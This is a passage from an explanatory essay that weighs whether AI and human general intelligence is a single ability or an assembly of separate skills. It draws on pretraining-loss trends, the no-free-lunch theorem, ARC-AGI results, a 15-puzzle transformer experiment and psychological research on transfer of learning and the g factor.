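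The history of AI gives some support to general methods. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years, methods that make use of more computation have beaten those built on human knowledge "by a large margin". Most researchers have worked as if the amount of computation available were fixed, and over a single project, building in expert knowledge can bring quicker improvement. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a few years later the general method has far more of it to use. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game.

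That program was Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter use as their example of a narrow machine. Search is a general method, but Deep Blue was a specialised system. Legg and Hutter note that a change in the rules of chess would have left it helpless without its programmers, while Kasparov would still have played well. A variant of AlphaGo's learning method later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. Only the method carried over, because DeepMind started training afresh for each game.

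Sutton's history is therefore good evidence that one method can work in many domains. But step two requires that a system trained in some domains also be good in others without starting its training again. Using the same method with separate training for each domain is what someone who holds the assembly view would recommend.

### What falling prediction loss shows

Pachocki's article includes measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text, from GPT-3.5 onward, using log-perplexity, or prediction loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A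 probability of 50 per cent for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 and 25 per cent gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction.

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for the evaluation group METR that the loss on this sample fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. By Raschka's definition, a fall of 0.156 means the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises by about 17 per cent.

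The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports this worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He doubts that Ord is right but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and its figures may not correct for that.

Even if the curve is accurate, loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by comparing models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss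 Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

These figures are weaker evidence against loss as a measure of capability than they seem, because loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, and most of the difference in scores comes from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He concludes that it tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, so a high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan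 warns that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

The recent acceleration also doesn't appear in broad measures of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note that found no matching break in the Epoch index or METR's own index. The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so their benchmark scores can improve while loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

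OpenAI's test sample is all code, so it can't show whether prediction improved in other domains. Even if average prediction error fell across many kinds of text, the model might have learned something that helps everywhere, as the single-ability view implies, or thousands of separate facts and habits, as the assembly view implies. Improvement on subjects that the extra training barely covered would be better evidence for the single-ability view.

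### Is the ability in one brain?

The main objection to the evolutionary argument is that human generality may belong to whole societies, in which each person learns only a few of the accumulated skills. No single person could build a Moon rocket. Its builders relied on one another, on machine tools and on centuries of written mathematics. People with brains much like today's lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone proved a theorem, and the change since then has mostly been in their knowledge and tools. If this objection is right, comparing a chimpanzee with the builders of a rocket is unfair, because the builders could draw on the knowledge and tools of a whole civilisation.

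Defenders can reply that culture is useful only to those who can absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn algebra, whereas a baby born in any society can grow up to be an engineer in another. Something in the individual brain must make the difference, and it works for whatever subjects the child's society teaches. Culture also can't fully explain new ideas, since the first person to work out a branch of mathematics had nobody to copy it from.

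The reply is convincing about learning but less so about discovery. Mathematicians who start a new branch have usually mastered several old ones, and they depend on colleagues to catch their mistakes. If the general ability is largely an ability to learn from others, that may help explain why language models became capable in so many domains once they trained on much of what people have written. They would then have less to draw on for problems that nobody has written anything useful about.

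The objection also raises the standard a machine has to meet. "Any problem that human thought can solve" includes problems that took many people several generations, so a machine as able as one gifted person would not be enough. It might need something like a society, with many copies that share what they find and test it against the world. AI companies can already run many copies, as they did for Claude Fable 5.2's prototype operating system, but those agents could test their work entirely on a computer.

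## The argument that generality is assembled skill by skill

The assembly view holds that a broad system is a collection of separate skills. This fits the history of AI before language models well, since narrow programs repeatedly mastered tasks that had seemed to need general intelligence. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay from 2014, gives chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving on cluttered roads as examples. A program that could do one of these could do little else, so the essay argues for lowering estimates of how feasible general intelligence is.

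Human abilities may also be assembled skill by skill. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round. They explain it by evolution, which made people very good at what their ancestors needed to survive. People feel general because they rarely attempt anything outside those skills.

Language models have weakened the historical argument, because one model can now draft a contract, prove a theorem and write a program. Someone who holds the assembly view can answer that the model's training data contained many contracts, proofs and programs.

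### The no-free-lunch theorem

The most formal argument for specialisation is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Under this theorem, no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

The smallest useful example has three points, A, B and C. A function assigns "yes" or "no" to each point, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the answers at A and B and predicts the answer at C. One learner always predicts the answer it saw at B, and another always predicts the opposite.

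| Answers at A and B | Functions that fit | Repeater's prediction for C | Reverser's prediction for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no | yes | no |
| yes, no | yes-no-yes, yes-no-no | no | yes |
| no, yes | no-yes-yes, no-yes-no | yes | no |
| no, no | no-no-yes, no-no-no | no | yes |

The two functions in each row differ only at C, so any prediction for C is right for exactly one of them. Both learners are therefore right for four of the eight functions. A cleverer learner would do no better, because it would see the same two answers and still have to pick "yes" or "no" in each row.

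Yampolskiy (2021) suggests in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. This doesn't work, because the procedure for choosing is itself a learner, so it too would be right for half of the eight functions.

The usual reply is that possible problems are not all equally likely to occur in the real world. Chollet makes this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, noting that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Suppose the all-yes and all-no functions each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six a twelfth of the time each. The repeater is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12, or two-thirds, and the reverser with probability one-third. Work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, which Yampolskiy also describes, suggests that physics tends to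 produce simple patterns that neural networks are well suited to learn, such as things being affected mostly by what is near them.

So the theorem leaves room for one learner that does well at everything people care about. But it still implies that a learner beats chance only if its assumptions fit the problem, and assumptions that fit one domain may fail in another. LeCun illustrates this with a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and the visual cortex has connections suited to finding patterns among neighbouring fibres. If a surgeon cut the nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed random order, no information would be lost, but LeCun is sure the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy.

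Nobody has performed that operation, but psychologists have found a milder case. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a very simple program that always goes next to the farthest remaining point. The instructions for the two tasks are almost the same, but people's habits of thought suit only the search for a short route.

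Goldfeder and colleagues go further and conclude from the theorem that specialists will beat generalists. The theorem alone doesn't support this, since one set of assumptions might suit many real domains. Their better argument is that a model has a limited number of parameters, so training it on one task can make it worse at another if the two tasks require conflicting changes to those parameters. Researchers call this negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by sending different queries to different subsets of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialisation inside a seemingly general system. They also see no conflict between specialisation and Sutton's history of general methods. They think a system for predicting protein shapes still benefits from working only on proteins, even though more computing power means its developers need to know less about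 proteins.

Limited resources can also favour breadth. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, considers a species that could, with the same effort, evolve to cope with either two easy situations or one hard one. If all three are equally common, the species gains more from coping with the two easy ones. Limited resources therefore make it hard to be the best at everything, but they don't rule out being fairly good at many things. That may not be enough to find a cure for a disease, which may take the best possible performance in a single domain.

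### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, which makes the assembly view easier to test. His definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much it practiced and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. For example, two students might speak equally good Portuguese after a month of lessons. If one already spoke Spanish, the other has shown more ability to learn. By the same reasoning, a program that needed ten million games to reach a certain level at chess is less intelligent than a person who reached it in a thousand.

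Because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by training it on more data, a test of learning must use tasks that nobody could have prepared for. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests to meet this requirement. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle but need only elementary ideas, such as counting and symmetry.

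Language models that answer immediately still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. Models did much better once they could reason at length before answering, which is some evidence against the idea that they only retrieve stored patterns. In a January 2025 comment reproduced by Willison (2025), Chollet wrote that passing the first version shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence. Developers can also generate grid puzzles in bulk and train on them, and the test then measures skill at those puzzles rather than the ability to learn.

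The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with 135 small game-like environments. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, the agent has to adapt to each new environment as it goes. The leaderboard plots every score against its cost because ARC Prize regards efficiency as part of intelligence. The blogger ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, against a human baseline of 100 per cent. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures describe only the spring of 2026.

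By July, a system called Tycho had a perfect score on the test's public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho keeps one continuous record of each game and can have a second program build a working simulation of the rules, which it checks against what has happened and uses to plan. Its score isn't comparable with the spring scores, which came from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, because anyone can study the public games in advance. But it suggests that the models may have failed partly because they kept poor track of what they had found out. If so, better note-taking tools could improve their performance in many unfamiliar games at once, without developers having to train them on each one.

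### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

LeCun judges intelligence by a standard close to Chollet's. According to The Decoder, he said in 2026 that real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, and that current language models therefore lack it. His quarrel with Hassabis began with *EP20* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck released on 15 December. His main example of human specialisation in that episode was chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues apply this to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, whom they consider good at chess only compared with other people.

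Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and the claim that people are generally intelligent doesn't require it. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as saying it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

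Hassabis has the better argument about chess. Generality is a matter of how many different things people can learn, and Carlsen could also learn law or carpentry, so LeCun's example of how well people play doesn't count against it. But Hassabis's other argument, that brains could in principle learn anything computable, is about universality, which he had just set aside. A system that would need a billion years to learn a task lacks the kind of generality that matters for solving problems in practice.

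LeCun's side also has a difficulty, because no system will ever count as general if it must handle every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since a machine that met this standard would do almost everything people hope AGI will do.

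LeCun and his co-authors expect progress to come from many specialised modules, together with "world models" that predict the consequences of actions, rather than from language models. One of their reasons is that a language model's errors build up. If each token has an independent chance e of going wrong beyond repair, the chance that n tokens contain no such error is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, this chance is 37 per cent for a thousand tokens and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand.

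The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never notices and fixes a mistake. If that were true, Claude Fable 5.2's agents could hardly have built their prototype operating system over eight days. The assumption may be closer to the truth in work where the model can't test its results.

### A model that learned solutions but not the rule

A very small model provides the clearest example of skill without full understanding. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained such a model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

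Bhatia first invented a language with 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board. Each symbol after that gives the next tile to move, and the full stop means that the puzzle is solved. He then used a conventional algorithm, the "teacher", to solve a million randomly scrambled boards, and wrote each solution as a sentence. The model had the same type of architecture as ChatGPT but was trained only on these sentences, to predict the next symbol, as in pretraining.

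Before training, the model chose moves at random, most of them physically impossible. Afterwards, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 new boards. It played exactly the moves the teacher would have played on 2,996 of them, found another route to the solution on two, and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the training set covered about 0.00001 per cent of them.

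Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made several unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It did much the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

The cause was the training data. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million would probably contain none. The model was almost perfect on boards like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply as the boards got easier, whereas a human learner would do worse as they got harder.

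The result is striking because every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had, in a sense, finished the puzzle a million times. But those boards came at the end of long sequences of moves, and the model had almost certainly never seen one written out as a starting position. A person who knows that the aim is to put the tiles in order can use that knowledge wherever the game begins. The model had learned a procedure that worked from the usual starting points, which was enough to match the teacher on nearly every random board.

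This is good evidence that a model can score almost perfectly on new examples without having learned the rule, provided that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. It is much weaker evidence about the best current models, which are vastly larger and have trained on far more varied material, including explanations of rules. Still, such models have had comparable gaps. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, August (2026) describes spending several hours in July testing models that could pass exams and work alone for hours on computer security, and finding them terrible at jigsaws. Newer models may well have improved.

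### Many specialised services

Bhatia's model could probably have learned to handle easy boards if he had added some to its training. AI companies can do the same on a much larger scale by finding tasks their models fail at and training the models on similar ones. If the training covers enough tasks, it might hardly matter whether the result is a single ability or many separate skills.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out a version of this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes a future in which broad capability comes from many AI services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or checking the design of a bridge. Some of the services would develop new ones for new tasks by gathering data, training a system and testing it. Together the services could take on almost any task, though none of them would need to be broad. Drexler also points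 out that a person has to learn and perform with the same brain, while developers can train a system in one place and then use it, unchanged, in many others.

Specialists may not combine easily, however. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with invented scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, which it multiplies to get a system's overall power. A specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, and so does one with scores of 5, 100 and 5. The essay supposes that these two work together so badly that their joint system scores only 21, 21 and 5, which gives it a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. The example doesn't show that real systems would combine this badly, but someone has to coordinate the specialists. A commenter on the essay gives the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between charming royalty for money, inspecting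 ships and testing the crew. Separate experts on these tasks could not have told him how to balance them.

Another commenter asks why, if specialists are so much easier to produce, people became chemical engineers before evolution produced a species specialised for the job. People probably did so because they have a general ability to learn and then specialise. In Drexler's collection, the services that develop other services would need a similar ability, since they would have to work out what data an unfamiliar task needs and how to tell whether a new system does it well. His account may therefore still require general intelligence, but in the development process rather than the finished product. Human engineers currently supply much of that intelligence.

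The Information Bottleneck summarises LeCun's view that extending the training of language models in this way will never lead to superintelligence, even with more synthetic data and thousands of people to teach the models. That is too pessimistic about tasks that recur. Millions of people need help with tax returns, so a company can afford to collect examples and fix one failure after another. The approach gets harder when tasks combine. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no company could build practice problems for every combination across all human work. A model will therefore always have gaps unless it can combine skills it learned separately.

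The best models can evidently do some combining. The two theoretical physics problems that Claude Fable 5.2 solved were open, so its training data can't have included their solutions, though it may have included every method the solutions used. More training on known tasks may not be enough when the necessary method or measurement doesn't exist yet. Bhatia could see which boards were missing because computer scientists had counted every arrangement of the 15 puzzle by its distance from the solution, but nobody has a similar count for a disease without a treatment.

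## How far learning transfers in people

People are the standard example of general intelligence, but the range of things they can do fits both the single-ability view and the assembly view. Psychologists have evidence that might help decide between them, from test scores and from experiments in which people practise one task and then try another.

### The general factor

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests.

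The general factor, g, summarises these correlations. One way to calculate it is to take the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, this sum captures (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46 per cent, of the variation. That is within the usual range of 40 to 60 per cent.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that g also predicts education, job performance and health. Values of g from two independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so g doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. But g is a statistic that summarizes correlations between test scores, and psychologists disagree about what causes those correlations.

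### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was that every test requires the same underlying ability, g, along with skills specific to that test. He described g as a form of mental energy. *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) describes later attempts to identify g with something in the brain. Candidates include processing speed and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Their associations with g often fail to replicate, and many neuroscientists doubt that any single mechanism corresponds to g.

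In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations don't require a general ability. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test used 40 of them at random, two tests would share 16 processes on average, which gives a correlation of 16/40, or 0.4. A statistician would find a general factor that accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation, even though people would have only 100 unrelated strengths and weaknesses. Two large sets of tests would also give similar estimates of g, because each set would use nearly all the processes.

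A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as a child grows. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes science lessons easier to follow, and those lessons give the child more to read about. Han van der Maas and colleagues modelled this mathematically in 2006. In a simplified version with ten equally variable abilities, the final level of each is its starting level plus 7 per cent of the final level of each of the others. The correlations between abilities are again about 0.4.

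Nobody could tell from these correlations alone which explanation is right, but the explanations differ more in what they imply about practice. If there is one general ability and practice strengthens it, people who improve at one test should improve at all of them. If tests share small processes, practising one test should help with another only as far as the two overlap. If mutualism is right, gains should spread gradually, mostly in children. A fourth possibility is that people have a single general ability that practice can't change.

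### Practice on narrow tasks

Schools around 1900 claimed that their lessons improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this by asking people to mark certain kinds of words on printed pages. One person practised marking verbs for 90 minutes and became 18 per cent faster at it, going from 417 seconds to 341, but only 3 per cent faster at marking other parts of speech. Another practised for about 250 minutes and became 30 per cent faster at marking verbs but 4 per cent faster at marking other parts of speech.

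Even these small gains may not be transfer, since eight people who had no practice became 5 to 14 per cent faster at three similar tests just by taking them twice. Accuracy changed erratically. On other parts of speech, the first person's errors fell from 15 to 4, while the second person's rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth thought that practice on one task helps with a new one when the two share identical elements. In one of their experiments, people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy then improved most on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, pairs that each include a practised letter. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and the figures for any one person are unreliable, but the idea of identical elements has held up well.

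Chess shows more clearly how specific a skill can be. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave three players five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On average, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur eight and a beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

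The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that years of play teach a master to recognise common groups of pieces, or "chunks", and to remember each group as one item. A master who can hold five chunks of four or five pieces can remember most of a real position, but a random board contains few familiar groups.

Three players are too few to rule out a small advantage, and later experiments found one. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments. In 12 of them, the strongest players remembered random boards better than the weakest. Players rated 400 points higher on Elo, the usual measure of chess strength, remembered about one more piece on random boards and five more on real ones. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters know so many chunks that a few turn up by chance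 even on a random board. If so, the small advantage also comes from knowing chess.

Sometimes a skill doesn't carry over even between two kinds of arithmetic. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) compared schoolchildren in India with children who worked in markets. Nearly all of the 1,436 working children surveyed did complex calculations effectively at work. The schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1 per cent of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The two groups surely differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a training experiment.

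### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of mental ability than people who don't play (about 7.5 points on the IQ scale), according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). This could be because chess makes people cleverer, or because clever people are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

To find out, researchers give lessons to some children and compare them with others. The result depends heavily on what the others do. If they do nothing new, the children who had lessons may score higher just because a new activity excited them or led them to expect to do better. An active control group, which does some other new activity, largely removes this problem. Sala and Gobet combined the available experiments on tests unlike the training itself and found these average gains, in standard deviations:

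| Training | Compared with children who did nothing new | Compared with an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Neither figure in the last column is clearly different from zero. The average gain from chess lessons was larger, at 0.34, but only one of those studies had an active control group, and it found a gain of 0.10. Working-memory training did produce near transfer, improving children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations compared with active controls.

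Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report similar results for a wider range of people and activities, including adults who played video games and older people who played exercise games. The average far-transfer gain was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they counted only studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often.

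They conclude that far-transfer effects "do not exist". That is too strong a claim about all learning, because most of these programmes were short and few researchers checked for effects a year later. The findings on music are also disputed. One review by the same two researchers, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, found almost no benefit in studies that used active controls or assigned children at random. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed the review's data and found a significant effect. According to that paper, the review left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. So the disagreement is partly about which results count as far transfer.

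### Gains that appeared later

The best evidence for far transfer from a short programme comes from an experiment with 572 children aged six and seven in Mainz, Germany, reported in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly chose 15 of 31 school classes to do working-memory exercises on a computer for half an hour a day, over 25 school days. The other classes had their normal maths and German lessons.

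Shortly after the training, the children who had done the exercises were better at working-memory tasks but not significantly better at anything else. About a year later, they were also ahead in geometry, on a standard test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns, and in controlling their impulses. These gains were between 0.24 and 0.38 standard deviations. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school, which usually leads to university.

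A placebo effect is an unlikely explanation, because the children didn't know they were in an experiment and excitement about a new activity should fade over a year. The delay fits mutualism better, since a child with a better working memory might learn a little more from each later lesson. Most earlier studies ended too soon to detect a delayed effect. But this was a single experiment with 31 classes, and the researchers had secondary-school data for only 393 of the children. The result needs to be replicated before it can outweigh the many studies that found no effect.

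A reading programme in the United States also improved pupils' maths. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 30 schools to two groups. Pupils in one group spent three years on a programme that taught reading through science and social studies, while the others had only the final year of it. The first group did better at maths 14 months after the programme ended.

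Better reading explained about half of that gain. The maths test consisted mostly of word problems, such as working out a cafeteria's milk order for Thursday from a description of Monday's. Reading is part of both tasks, so Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected some of this transfer. The other half has no established explanation.

### What a year of school adds

School is much longer and broader than any of these programmes, and it does raise intelligence test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of 615,812 people. A simple comparison of people with more and less education would be misleading, because children who score well tend to stay in education longer. The studies used three ways of getting round this:

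- Some compared people who had similar scores when young but then spent different numbers of years in education. An extra year added 1.2 IQ points.
- Others used changes in the law. In the 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, starting at different times in different places, and the army later tested young men when they were called up. An extra year added 3.7 points in Norway and 2.1 points on average across studies of this kind.
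- Others compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. An extra year added 5.2 points.

The second figure is the most convincing, because the pupils didn't choose to stay longer. It applies mainly to those who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed. The third may overstate lasting gains, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of that kind that followed the children into adulthood. In the first group of studies, the gain shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. The studies of changes in the law found no such decline, even in people aged about 70.

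It is less clear whether school raises general ability or many separate skills. In favour of general ability, an extra year of compulsory school added about 2.3 points on tests that don't require outside knowledge, such as tests of reasoning and memory. So school does more than teach facts that appear in tests. But a year of school also includes hundreds of hours of practice at reading, calculating, concentrating and answering questions under time pressure, which could raise scores on many tests without improving any single ability behind them.

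One way to tell is to check which scores rise most. The gains should be largest on the tests that depend most on general ability if school improves that ability, and on whatever teachers spend most time on if it improves separate skills. The studies of starting dates show some sign of the second pattern, since an extra year added 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 on other tests, but that doesn't rule out a general gain as well. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question because most studies had measured performance on specific tests rather than g. They also knew of no study that had tested whether the extra IQ points from school themselves lead to better work or health.

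### Correlated abilities and practice

The training studies show that abilities can be correlated even when practising one does not improve the others. People with long legs also tend to have long arms, but surgery to lengthen someone's legs would not lengthen their arms. Similarly, people who are good at chess tend to be good at reasoning tests, but chess lessons seem to do little for children's reasoning.

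The experimental results are also compatible with people having a general ability to learn that evolution produced and that a few months of practice can't improve much. Someone who learns nothing about physics from chess lessons can still learn physics later, perhaps using the same ability they used to learn chess. Most of the experiments measured how well people did on a test, not how quickly they could learn a new subject.

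This distinction matters for step two, the claim that a machine trained mostly on other problems will solve a new one. A child brings an evolved brain to the first lesson, whereas a language model starts with random numbers and has to get any general ability from its training. Weak transfer from chess lessons doesn't rule out that training on mathematics could make a model better at medicine, though the correlations between people's test scores don't establish that it will. The human evidence gives more reason to expect wide gains from long, varied training, such as school, than from intensive practice in one domain.

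## Why AI models' scores rise together

A new AI model usually beats its predecessor at mathematics, coding, science questions and much else at once. When Google released Gemini 3 in 2025, it published a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model outscored its competitors. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, starts from that table and examines why scores on such different tests improve together. They may do so because the tests all require the same underlying ability (the single-ability view) or because Google worked on all of the skills tested (the assembly view).

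Correlations between people's test scores turned out to be poor evidence that learning transfers. Models' scores correlate more strongly, but one explanation, which doesn't apply to people, is that companies deliberately improve many skills from one model to the next.

### How strongly the scores correlate

Researchers usually measure this with principal component analysis. As when psychologists calculate g for people, they look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, here between models. This sum is the first component, and its strength is the share of the variation that it captures. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, then

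share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reports an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks. If five tests all correlated at that level, their first principal component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.82)/5, or 86 per cent, of the variance in their standardised scores. For the five tests that Krakauer analysed most closely, using 19 models, the figure was 90 per cent.

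The share depends on the number of tests and on how strongly they correlate. With a correlation of 0.5 between tests, the share is 75 per cent for two tests and just over 52 per cent for twenty. Some researchers also use factor analysis, which is designed to leave out variation that belongs to only one test, such as the effect of an odd answer format. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

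Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in a much larger sample than Krakauer's. They selected 591 distinct models from a public website and compared their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the models' scores.

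Part of that difference comes from the tests. Half of the models' tests had 300 questions or more, so luck had little effect on the scores. Tests with 52 questions or fewer still correlated at 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full set of human ones, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence", because a high score may reflect what a model has already learned rather than how well it handles something new.

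Later studies found similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for almost 70 per cent in another dataset, though two smaller factors were also stronger than chance would produce.

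Models' rankings on different benchmarks correlate nearly as strongly across subjects as within them. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories.

### Did reasoning models weaken the pattern?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to decline. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64 per cent among models released since September 2024, when companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer. The decline is plausible, since training a model to reason at length may improve its mathematics much more than its general knowledge.

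The evidence for a decline is very weak, however, because the first group contained eight models and the second only four. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see what chance would produce. With seven models and four tests, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. It would do so more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

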